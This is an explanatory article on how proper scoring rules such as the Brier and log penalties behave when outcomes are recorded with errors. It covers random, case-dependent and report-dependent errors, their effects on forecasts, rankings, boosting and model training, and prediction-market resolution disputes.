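# Proper scoring rules when the evaluator is noisy or wrong

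## What does it mean for a score to reward honesty?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast, and the outcome that followed, into a number. Weather services use scoring rules to grade forecasters, prediction platforms use them to rank their members, and engineers train machine-learning models to minimise them. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can get the best expected score only by stating the probability they really hold. That guarantee assumes that the outcome in the formula is what actually happened. In practice, the outcome comes from a source such as a rain gauge, a clerk, a panel of paid labellers, or a program that marks answers. All of these make mistakes, so the honest forecast may no longer have the best expected score.

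### Hedging, and a penalty that defeats it

The worry about forecasters gaming their grades came from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that an arbitrary grading scheme tempts a forecaster into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will grade well than to work out the weather. Brier's remedy was to ask for a probability and grade it by squared error. Write r for the report, a number between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier penalty is (r − y)², and lower is better. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice this one.)

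Brier tried the score on ten real forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. The averages given here are half the published ones, to match the formula above. A forecaster who gave a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have averaged 0.21, and one who gave 0.2 every time would have averaged 0.22. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, averaged about 0.1.

To see why the squared penalty leaves no room for hedging, suppose the forecaster believes that rain has probability p. The expected score of a report r is the average of its two possible penalties, weighted by how likely each one is:

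p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to r is −2p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r, which simplifies to 2(r − p). It is negative below p, zero at p and positive above it, so only r = p minimizes the expected penalty. The expected penalty also equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is unavoidable because the weather is uncertain, and the second is the added penalty for reporting something other than p. With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a report of 0.9 and 0.30 for a report of 1.

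The other standard choice, the log penalty, is −log r if the event happens and −log(1 − r) if it doesn't. Its expected value has derivative (r − p)/(r(1 − r)), which again is zero only at r = p. The log penalty is far harsher at the extremes. The forecasting site Metaculus derives its scores from the log rule, written as a reward. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecast of 0% on something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity.

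Some sensible-looking penalties don't reward honesty. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, discuss two familiar examples. Under the absolute error |r − y|, the expected penalty is a straight line in r, so the best report is always 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Counting wrong yes-or-no calls does a little better, but a forecaster who believes 0.7 gets the same expected penalty for reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. Brehmer and Gneiting class this rule as proper, meaning that honesty is among the best reports, but not strictly proper, which would require honesty to be the only best report.

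### Where proper rules come from

The Brier and log penalties belong to a large family with a simple recipe. Take any strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that bends upward throughout, and write G′ for its slope. Then the penalty

S(r, y) = −G(r) − G′(r)(y − r)

is strictly proper. A picture makes the reason plain. A report r picks out the tangent line that touches the curve at r, and the penalty is minus the height of that line above 0 or above 1, depending on the outcome. Because the line is straight, its average height over the two outcomes equals its height above p. So the forecaster wants the tangent that stands highest above p. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so no tangent can stand higher above p than the curve does, and only the tangent drawn at r = p gets that high.

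John McCarthy stated a result of this kind in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a general version: every strictly convex function gives a strictly proper rule in this way, and, apart from some technical conditions about infinite scores, every strictly proper rule comes from such a function. They write scores as rewards, so their signs are reversed. The same construction covers events with many possible outcomes, with a list of probabilities in place of the single number r.

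The recipe also gives the price of a wrong report. Subtract the expected penalty of the honest report from that of r, and what remains is

G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r)

the gap, measured at p, between the curve and the tangent drawn at r. Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. It is never negative, and for a strictly proper rule it is zero only when r = p. For the log penalty it is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

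| | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Curve G(r) | r² − r | r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r) |
| Extra cost of reporting r when the truth is p | (r − p)² | p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) |
| Extra cost at p = 0.7, r = 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| Extra cost at p = 0.7, r = 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.082 |

The last two rows show that both rules give the best score to the same report but differ in how heavily they penalize the others. The Brier penalty for a miss of 0.2 is the same in either direction, while the log penalty is nearly twice as large when the miss is towards certainty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper rules can therefore rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

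### The outcome that enters the formula

In these derivations, p is the probability that y equals 1, and the minimum is at p whether y is the actual weather or something else. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely but expects the station's logbook, which misses some showers, to show rain with probability 60%. If the forecast is scored against the logbook, the best report is 0.6. The rule is still strictly proper, but it rewards an honest forecast of the logbook entry rather than of the rain.

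"Proper" is thus always short for "proper relative to some distribution of outcomes", and the relevant distribution is that of the recorded outcomes used in the formula. Gneiting and Raftery define a rule as proper relative to a class of probability distributions, but that class only fixes which distributions the forecaster may hold and state. The definition doesn't cover whether the outcome was recorded correctly. *Being Properly Improper* (Sypherd, Nock and Sankar, 2021) makes the same point about machine learning. If something has corrupted the training labels, only the corrupted probability minimises a strictly proper penalty.

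It helps to have separate names for the two outcomes. Let y be the true outcome and z the recorded outcome, and call whatever supplies z the evaluator. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, describe an evaluator of yes-or-no events by two numbers:

- the false-positive rate e0, the chance that a true "no" goes down as "yes";
- the false-negative rate e1, the chance that a true "yes" goes down as "no".

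Youden's index, J = 1 − e0 − e1, measures how informative the record is. Suppose a gauge shows rain on 5% of dry days and misses it on 20% of wet ones. It shows rain with probability 0.80 on wet days and 0.05 on dry days, and J is the difference, 0.75. A perfect evaluator has J = 1, while one that always answers "yes" or tosses a coin has J = 0. Liu and Chen prove that z carries no information about y exactly when J = 0. An evaluator with negative J is misleading but still informative, because reversing all its verdicts changes the sign of J.

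J differs from accuracy. If an event happens in 1% of cases, an evaluator that always records "no" is right 99% of the time but has J = 0.

With more than two classes, two error rates are not enough, so the error rates go in a matrix T, which gives the probability that each true class is recorded as each possible class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives each true class a row, while *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) gives it a column, so combining formulas from different papers may require transposing T. With true classes as rows, the yes-or-no matrix has rows (1 − e0, e0) and (e1, 1 − e1). Its determinant is J, so it has an inverse unless the evaluator is useless. Some of the later corrections rely on this inverse.

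### Three kinds of error

Two fixed error rates, one for "yes" and one for "no", fully describe an evaluator only if its mistakes depend on nothing but the true outcome. Such mistakes are random errors, even if the two rates differ. A clerk who hits the wrong key one time in fifty when typing up the day's results makes random errors, and so does a gauge that misses one wet day in five, provided it is equally likely to miss any wet day.

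When errors are case-dependent, the chance of a mistake also varies with the question. A radiologist, for example, may read sharp scans almost perfectly and blurred ones badly. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes crowd labellers' random slips, which are probably easy to fix, from errors on items that are hard for any human to classify, which seem harder to fix. An average can hide cases where the labels are misleading, so *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 for every case, which keeps the label informative everywhere. Suppose the radiologist has J = 0.9 on the nine scans in ten that are sharp and J = −0.3 on the rest, with disease equally common in both groups. The overall J is a respectable 0.78, even though a positive reading on a blurred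 scan makes disease less likely.

Report-dependent errors are more likely for some reports than for others. For example, an examiner may give the benefit of the doubt to students who sound confident, and students can learn to sound confident. The usual models of label noise do not include such errors, because the labels in a data set exist before anyone fits a model to it. Report-dependent errors can occur when the evaluator sees the answer before giving a verdict.

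The three kinds of error are listed in order of increasing difficulty. Random errors follow known odds, so a designer can calculate their average effect over many cases. Case-dependent errors form a pattern that a forecaster can learn to predict, and a forecaster can cause report-dependent errors by choosing what to report.

### Who or what picks the report

Proper scores have three main uses, and the evaluator enters each of them differently.

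The oldest use of proper scoring rules is grading and paying forecasters. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. But people do not always respond to a scoring rule as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied the binarized scoring rule, a widely respected method in which a better score gives a better chance at a fixed prize. Telling participants about the incentives made their reports less truthful and tended to shift them towards the middle of the scale. So even with a perfect evaluator, a strictly proper rule does not ensure that people report honestly, although honesty is their best strategy.

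The same formulas apply to fitting a model to labelled data. The model produces a probability for each example, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty over the data. With the log penalty this is maximum likelihood, probably the most common way to estimate a probability distribution. The p in the derivation is now the share of positive labels among examples that look alike, rather than a person's belief. Waghmare and Ziegel review a theorem showing that the same rules work under both interpretations, since a rule is strictly proper if and only if minimising its average penalty recovers these conditional probabilities for any kind of data.

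The most recent use of proper scoring rules is in reinforcement learning, where a model becomes more likely to repeat answers that were rewarded. Reasoning models are commonly trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer the model knows. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a language model state its confidence along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty on that confidence from its reward. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy hardly changed (62.1%, against 63.0% with the 1-or-0 reward). The evaluator was an exact text match, so it marked correct answers wrong if they were worded differently from the expected answer.

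Reinforcement learning can move a model in the same direction, on average, as ordinary fitting. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward scheme in which a model picks one option at random according to its own probabilities, then receives 1 minus the probability it gave that option if the choice was right, and minus that probability if it was wrong. The average training step is exactly half a gradient descent step on the Brier penalty, summed over the options. The paper recommends the sampled version when only the result of the chosen action is ever revealed, and minimising the penalty directly when the labels are known.

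In both kinds of training, an optimiser finds the report without needing to understand the evaluator. A human forecaster has to notice that the logbook misses showers before lowering the forecast chance of rain to match it. Training shifts a model's probabilities towards whatever scores well against the record, even where the record is wrong. If blurred scans are labelled healthy too often, a model that can tell blurred scans from sharp ones will learn to give the blurred ones too low a probability of disease.

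## Where does the best report move when outcomes are recorded with random errors?

If an evaluator makes only random errors, anyone who knows its two error rates, e0 and e1, can work out how often the record will show "yes". If the event has probability p, a "yes" can get into the record in two ways. Either the event happens and the evaluator catches it, which has probability p(1 − e1), or the event doesn't happen and the evaluator records it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)e0. The sum is

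q = p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0 = e0 + J·p

where J = 1 − e0 − e1 is Youden's index. Since a strictly proper rule rewards an honest forecast of the recorded outcome, the best report is q, and it is the same under every strictly proper rule.

If an evaluator has e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2, then J = 0.7, and the best report for an event with a true probability of 0.9 is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73. For an event with a true probability of 0.01, the best report is 0.107, more than ten times the true probability. The best report ranges from 0.1 for an impossible event to 0.8 for a certain one. The best report q equals the true probability p only when p = e0/(e0 + e1), which is 1/3 here. For any other p, q lies between p and 1/3, at 70% of p's distance from 1/3.

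To see why, suppose the evaluator records the truth 70% of the time and otherwise ignores the event and spins a wheel that lands on "yes" one time in three. A true "no" is then recorded as "yes" with probability 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, and a true "yes" as "no" with probability 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, as required. The expected penalty is therefore 0.7 times the expected penalty for forecasting the event plus 0.3 times the expected penalty for forecasting the wheel, for which the best report is 1/3. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, use this decomposition for equal error rates, where the wheel becomes a fair coin. They point out that the coin's part of the penalty works like regularisation, the extra penalty on confident predictions that statisticians often add on purpose.

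Sypherd and colleagues call any change from a true probability p to a recorded probability q a twist, and prove that a strictly proper penalty cannot undo one. Such a penalty recovers p only where the twist leaves p unchanged, which in the example is only at 1/3. They propose instead an adjustable penalty that is deliberately not proper.

### The price of honesty

The choice of rule does affect how much an honest forecaster loses. Reporting p when the best report is q raises the expected penalty by (p − q)² under the Brier penalty and by the relative entropy between q and p under the log penalty. These are the usual formulas for a wrong report, with q in place of the true probability. With e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2, the increases are as follows.

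| True probability, reported honestly | Best report | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.107 | 0.009 | 0.162 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.029 | 0.115 |
| 0.99 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.040 | infinite |

Under the Brier penalty, reporting p honestly instead of making the best report raises the expected penalty by (e0 + e1)² times the squared distance between p and the fixed point at 1/3, which is at most 0.04 here. Under the log penalty, the increase is unbounded. If an honest forecaster is certain of an event and reports 1, there is a 20% chance that the event will be recorded as "no" and the penalty will be infinite.

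The two rules also differ in which honest reports add most to the expected penalty, compared with the best report. Under the Brier penalty, an honest 0.9 adds about three times as much as an honest 0.01. Under the log penalty, an honest 0.9 adds less than an honest 0.01, because an event with a true probability of 0.01 is still recorded as "yes" about one time in nine, and the log penalty is severe when the forecaster had all but ruled out the recorded outcome. Under either rule, forecasters have more reason to shade their reports when their honest probability is near 0 or 1 than when it is close to 1/3.

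### Noise in the score itself

Random errors can also occur after the outcome is recorded, for instance if faulty software adds a small random amount to each penalty. If the average of that amount doesn't depend on the report, it changes the expected penalty for every report equally, so the best report is still p. The score on any one question becomes less reliable, but the random amounts average out over many questions.

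An error in the outcome changes the score by an amount that depends on the report. For a report r, changing a "yes" to a "no" changes the Brier penalty from (1 − r)² to r², an increase of 2r − 1. That is 0.8 for a report of 0.9 and zero for a report of 0.5, so a forecaster can reduce this increase by reporting a lower probability. Changing a "no" to a "yes" lowers the penalty by the same amount. Suppose p = 0.9 and the evaluator records a true "yes" as a "no" in 18% of all cases and a true "no" as a "yes" in 1%. The errors then add 0.17 × (2r − 1) to the expected penalty, which has a slope of 0.34 in r. Without errors, the expected penalty is (r − p)² plus a constant, with slope 2(r − p). The two slopes sum to zero at r = 0.73, where the expected penalty is lowest.

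Random errors in outcomes have a predictable average effect in the long run, but that effect is not zero. Collecting more outcomes only makes it clearer that a report of 0.73 scores best.

### Useless evaluators, misleading evaluators and many classes

When J = 0, the formula gives q = e0 for every p. The best report is then the same for a forecaster who is sure of rain and one who is sure of sunshine, so a reader learns nothing about the weather from it.

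When J is negative, q falls as p rises. For example, if e0 = 0.6 and e1 = 0.7, J is −0.3, so a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.33 and a true probability of 0.1 becomes 0.57. Readers who don't know that J is negative will mistake the least likely events for the most likely.

With more than two classes, the calculation is the same but uses the whole error matrix T. The probability that the evaluator records class j is the sum, over all true classes i, of p_i times the chance that the evaluator records i as j. Under every strictly proper rule, the best report is again the list of these recorded probabilities. Suppose an evaluator records class A as class B 40% of the time and makes no other mistakes. If A, B and C have true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best report is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. This report makes B the most likely class instead of A, even though the evaluator records every class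 correctly more often than not.

Random errors can also change how cases rank by their best reports for a class. Suppose one case has true probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another has 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Class B is twice as likely in the second case, but its best report is lower there, at 0.40 compared with 0.44 in the first. This can't happen with two classes and positive J.

### What survives in the reports

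With two classes and J above zero, q rises whenever p does. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this for a family of corruptions that includes random errors. If an inspector can visit only the hundred buildings most likely to have a fault, ranking by q selects the same hundred as ranking by p.

Measures that depend only on order therefore fare well. The best known is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen true "yes" has a higher report than a randomly chosen true "no". Let a be the share of recorded "yes" cases that are really "no", and b the share of recorded "no" cases that are really "yes". Menon and colleagues show that

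AUC on the record = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

As long as a + b is below 1, the model with the higher true AUC also has the higher expected AUC on the recorded outcomes, so we can choose between two models without knowing the error rates in the record. The same formula holds for the balanced error, the average of a classifier's error rates on the two classes.

The formula also gives the amount by which recording errors lower the measured AUC, which depends on how common the event is. With e0 = 0.1, e1 = 0.2 and an event that happens half the time, models with true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 score about 0.78 and 0.71 against the recorded outcomes. If the event happens only once in a hundred cases, more than nine in ten recorded "yes" cases are false alarms, and the same two models score about 0.529 and 0.522. Their order is still correct on average, but the gap between them has shrunk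 from 0.10 to 0.007, and detecting it would take a very large test set.

This immunity of the AUC doesn't automatically carry over to training. A count of wrongly ordered pairs has no slope for an optimiser to follow, so engineers train on a smoother loss instead. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove that label errors add terms to that loss that vary with the model, so the model that scores best on the recorded labels may not be the best on the true ones. The extra terms are constant for losses they call symmetric, but a model trained on those losses can't recover the probability of the outcome.

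Cut-offs need more care than rankings. Someone who acts when an event is more likely than not uses a cut-off of 0.5, and the matching cut-off for q is e0 + J/2 = (1 − e1 + e0)/2, or 0.45 in the example. Anyone who keeps using 0.5 will make the wrong decision for events with true probabilities between 0.5 and 0.57. Mistakes are worse at low cut-offs. If a clinic treats every patient whose risk is above 5%, using a model fitted to such records, the correct cut-off for the model's output is 0.135. A clinic that keeps the 5% cut-off will treat everybody, because q is never below 0.1.

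By the same reasoning, recording errors don't always make an honest report score worse than other reports. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes elementary scoring rules, each of which has a single cut-off and treats all reports on the same side of it alike. Under such a rule, an honest report does worse only if the cut-off lies between p and q. When p = 0.9 and q = 0.73, the honest report is still among the best if the cut-off is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. The errors can be harmless because these rules, which are proper but not strictly proper, ignore most differences between reports.

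If the two error rates are equal and below one half, the cut-off stays at 0.5, so the more likely outcome is also the more likely one to be recorded. Sypherd and colleagues call a twist "Bayes blunting" if it moves a probability towards 1/2 without crossing it, and they show that symmetric noise has this effect. Unequal error rates can move a probability across 1/2 or further from it. In the running example, a true 0.9 moves towards 1/2, to 0.73, but a true 0.55 crosses it to 0.485, and a true 0.4 moves away from it to 0.38. With several classes, noise is symmetric if every wrong class is an equally likely mistake. The most likely class then remains the most likely to be recorded as long as the evaluator records the right class more often than any particular wrong one. With ten classes, this holds even when the error rate is almost 90%.

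Symmetric noise also leaves classifiers in the same expected order when they are scored by their share of wrong answers, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. If a classifier's true error rate is E and the evaluator flips each label with probability e, the classifier's expected error rate on the recorded labels is e + (1 − 2e)E. With 20% of labels flipped, classifiers that are right 90% and 80% of the time appear to be right 74% and 68% of the time. The order can change if the evaluator flips "yes" and "no" labels at different rates, because the noise then reduces the weights of a missed "yes" and a false alarm by different proportions.

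### Forecasters can change places

Probability scores don't share this protection, even when the noise is symmetric. Suppose two forecasters predict a long series of events, each with a true probability of 0.9. One honestly reports 0.9 every time, and the other is timid and reports 0.7. Scored against the true outcomes, their expected Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.13, so the honest forecaster does better. Scored against the record of the evaluator with e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2, the penalties are 0.226 and 0.198, so the timid one does better. The best report is 0.73, and any report between 0.56 and 0.9 beats the honest one. The timid forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the evaluator's errors to win, and becomes more likely to win as the number of events grows.

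If both forecasters had adjusted their reports to 0.73 and 0.59 using the formula, the honest one would have stayed ahead. The reversal comes from comparing unadjusted reports with a noisy record.

Much lower error rates can reverse the ranking of two forecasters when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) lists noisy labels as a problem in testing AI systems on forecasting questions, and cites error rates of 1% to 5% when an automated search tool determines the outcomes. If the error rate is 3% in both directions and each event has a true probability of 0.99, the best report is about 0.96. Under the log penalty, a forecaster who says 0.99 beats one who says 0.95 by 0.025 per question on an accurate record, but loses by 0.024 on the noisy one. The Brier penalty also reverses the order, but the gap on the noisy record is less than 0.001 per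 question, which few tests are large enough to detect.

Comparing forecasters whose records differ in quality is also unsafe. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, stress that errors in the labels set a minimum expected penalty, which remains even when the report is exactly q. Someone who always knew what would happen could have a Brier penalty of 0 on a perfect record. On the record in the running example, the same person could do no better than 0.16 on average when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that a proper rule doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of forecasts, whether of events or measured quantities, when they are scored against observations with different amounts of noise. It adds that noisy observations generally favour more spread-out forecasts.

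### When a model cannot give the best report

So far the forecaster could report any number for any event, but a fitted model may not be able to. A simple model has only a few adjustable weights, so changing them to improve its report on one case can worsen its report on another. A well-known result about boosting shows how much harm this limitation can do when outcomes are recorded with random errors.

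Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, adjusting one weight at a time to reduce a total penalty. The sign of the vote gives the predicted class, and its size gives the confidence. Many versions use a convex penalty that falls towards zero as a correct vote becomes more confident. The log penalty is one of these when a standard formula converts votes to probabilities. Long and Servedio (2009) prove in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that for any such penalty, and any symmetric error rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a small data set that boosting classifies perfectly after training on clean labels but gets half wrong after training on noisy ones.

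Their data set has four examples, all with the true label "yes". Each example consists of two numbers, and the vote is a weighted sum of the two. For a small number γ, the examples are:

- (1, 0), which Long and Servedio call the "large margin" example;
- (γ, 5γ), the "puller";
- (γ, −γ), which appears twice, the "penalizers".

Putting all the weight on the first number classifies everything correctly. With clean labels, a booster can increase that weight without limit, and all the penalties fall towards zero. With random errors, some copies of the large-margin example are labelled "no", and a large first weight makes the model confidently wrong about them. The first weight therefore has to stay moderate, which leaves the other three examples with votes close to zero because γ is so small. The only way to make the model more confident about them overall is to raise the second weight. This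 helps the puller more than it hurts the two penalizers together, because the puller's second number is five times the size of each penalizer's. The second weight rises until the model classifies both penalizers as "no".

For example, suppose γ = 0.01, the evaluator flips one label in ten, and we minimise the log penalty. The best report is 0.9 for all four examples, but the best model of this form gives 0.91 to the large-margin example, 0.72 to the puller and 0.46 to each penalizer. No choice of the two weights can produce 0.9 for all four, even though the penalty is strictly proper and the noise is mild.

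Long and Servedio also show that two common precautions, stopping the training early and limiting the total size of the weights, do not prevent the failure. Many readers concluded that convex penalties were at fault. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014), for example, cites the theorem and offers experimental support for BrownBoost, a boosting method with a non-convex penalty. But *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) had already remarked that the results left it unclear whether robustness depends on the loss, the algorithm or their combination.

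Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, treated the theorem as a paradox. With symmetric noise, the best report for each example is still above 1/2, and strictly proper penalties are supposed to lead to that report. Yet the theorem covers such penalties, and the fitted classifier does no better than a coin flip. They first extended the theorem to strictly proper penalties that treat "yes" and "no" differently, for which the result can be even worse than a coin flip. They then designed ModaBoost, a booster that can build several kinds of model under the same penalties. On Long and Servedio's data, it failed as the theorem predicts when it built weighted sums, but it reached the best report when it built decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers. A tree needs only one step because it starts from a single number for all cases, which is enough for these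 data.

The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), attributes the failure to the linear model class rather than to the loss or the algorithm. The case is convincing for this data set, since only the kind of model changed while the penalty, the noise and the booster stayed the same. Long and Servedio had made a similar point. Their proof forces linear models to choose between many errors with small penalties and a few with large ones, and they noted that an unrestricted model could give all its errors the same small penalty by lowering its confidence everywhere. The 2022 version of the reply argued more cautiously that blaming the model alone would also be a mistake. Someone who needs a linear model, perhaps because it is easy to interpret, may still have to give up a proper or convex penalty.

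The problem can also arise outside artificial data. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for probabilities, fits an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Even if the true probabilities follow such a curve exactly, the recorded ones run from e0 to 1 − e1, which is 0.1 to 0.8 in the running example. No logistic regression levels off at those values, so random errors can leave a model that fits the true probabilities unable to fit the recorded ones.

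A penalty can also be robust to noise and still produce a poor classifier. The "unhinged" loss, which is linear in the vote, leads to the same linear classifier with or without symmetric label errors, if the total size of the weights is limited. But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a simple data set on which that classifier is wrong half the time even when every label is correct. Noise can also make the best report harder to compute. According to *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (2025), a very simple problem with several classes is easy to learn from perfect labels but hard to learn from labels with a little random noise, at least for the broad family of algorithms that work from averages over the data.

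Flexible models such as neural networks have the opposite problem. They can represent q, but they can also memorise the individual errors in a finite data set. Toner and Storkey describe a two-class problem in which the input determines the correct class, but the evaluator flips 40% of the labels. The floor for the average log penalty is 0.673, yet a network that memorises every label can reach a training penalty of 0. A training penalty well below the floor therefore suggests that the model has memorised the evaluator's errors.

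A few label errors can sometimes improve a model. When a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, the log penalty keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite set of weights is best. Lee and Barber show that a small share of flipped labels prevents this, because extremely confident predictions then incur large penalties on the flipped examples. For a fixed number of features, their error bound is lowest when the share of flipped labels shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as much data makes the best share about a tenth as large.

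## What is the best report to an evaluator who is wrong in a consistent way?

An evaluator with case-dependent errors has a separate pair of error rates for each case. A radiologist, for instance, may miss 5% of tumours on sharp scans and 60% on blurred ones. The calculation for random errors still works, but only one case at a time. For a case x with true probability p(x), the evaluator records "yes" with probability

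q(x) = e0(x) + J(x)·p(x), where J(x) = 1 − e0(x) − e1(x)

and q(x) is the best report under every strictly proper rule. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, build their analysis on this formula. With random errors, a reader who knew e0 and e1 could convert any best report back into the true probability. With case-dependent errors the conversion differs from case to case, and the order of two cases can reverse:

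| | Sharp scan | Blurred scan |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of a tumour | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False-negative rate | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Best report | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The patient who is twice as likely to have a tumour gets the lower report, even though J is positive for both scans. A reader who sees 0.33 and doesn't know the type of scan can't tell whether the true probability is 0.80 or 0.31 (for a sharp scan).

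More data doesn't correct the reports. A model's reports for blurred scans may be uncertain after it is fitted to a few dozen of the radiologist's readings, but after many thousands they will settle on values like 0.33, because an honest report of 0.80 would add 0.22 to the expected Brier penalty each time. Second opinions don't help either if the colleagues share the weakness. If eleven radiologists each independently miss 60% of the tumours on blurred scans, their majority vote misses 75%.

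### When order or classification survives

Menon and colleagues first consider an evaluator who is equally likely to err in either direction on a given case, at a rate f(x) that varies between cases but stays below 1/2. The formula then becomes

q(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x))·(p(x) − 1/2)

The errors move each case's probability towards 1/2 by a different amount, but never across it. A model flexible enough to learn q therefore still puts every case on the correct side of a 0.5 cut-off. If the model learns q imperfectly, its excess error rate on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2f) times its excess error rate on the recorded labels, with f set to its highest value. If the highest error rate is 40%, that factor is 5.

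No other cut-off has this protection. To act whenever the true probability exceeds t, one must act whenever the report exceeds t + f(x)(1 − 2t). This cut-off varies by case, whereas a single adjusted cut-off was enough under random errors. For example, a clinic that treats patients whose risk exceeds 5% would need a cut-off of 5.9% for scans that the radiologist misreads 1% of the time, and 32% for those misread 30% of the time.

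Rankings need stronger conditions, because equal error rates don't preserve order. A true probability of 0.9 with a 40% error rate gives a best report of 0.58, while a true probability of 0.7 with a 5% error rate gives 0.68. Menon and colleagues prove that the order does survive if J is positive for every case and three other conditions hold:

- the error rates depend on the case only through some score that ranks cases as p does;
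- neither rate rises as p moves away from 1/2 in either direction;
- the difference e1 − e0 never grows as the score rises.

Under the first two conditions, the evaluator errs most on the toss-ups, so clear cases move least towards the middle and the toss-ups can't overtake them. The third condition requires misses to fall at least as fast as false alarms as a probable "yes" becomes clearer, because fewer misses raise q but fewer false alarms lower it.

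The paper suggests that human labellers behave roughly like this, since people make more mistakes on harder items. That is reasonable if whatever makes an item hard for the labeller also makes the forecaster uncertain. It fails for the blurred scan, where a forecaster who knows the patient's history may be fairly sure of a tumour that the radiologist can't see.

In one experiment, researchers flipped 45% of the training labels on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, using errors that met the conditions. An algorithm called the Isotron, which fits both a weighted sum and a rising curve that turns the sum into a probability, then reached 81% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, compared with 69% for an ordinary linear model. So a suitable method can use the order that survives the errors, although the experiment doesn't show whether real labellers meet the conditions.

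### Traders who forecast the ruling

In prediction markets, people bet money on what an evaluator will decide. A "yes" share pays a dollar if the platform resolves the question as "yes", whatever really happened, so its expected payout is q dollars. Traders therefore have to forecast the ruling as well as the event.

On Polymarket's international platform, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on disputed questions. Voters in the minority lose part of their stake, so they too have a reason to predict the majority. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes a market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On the evening of 29 March, the price of "yes" rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news of a conversation, apparently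 because a UMA voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a "yes" vote on the chat platform Discord. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched sides, the odds flipped, and the market resolved as "no".

A similar thing happened in January 2026, after US forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The raid was public knowledge, but Polymarket ruled that it didn't count as an invasion, because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Quartz reported that the market's odds of an invasion fell below 5% after this clarification. Anyone who took that price as the chance of an invasion in the everyday sense would have misunderstood it.

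Traders can also learn from past rulings. In 2025, they bet on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. A UMA community member quoted by DL News argued that the criteria required only that the media believe his outfit was a suit, and that they overwhelmingly did. Yet according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, "yes" never traded above 20 cents in the final window, because most traders based their prices on earlier resolutions. The market resolved as "no".

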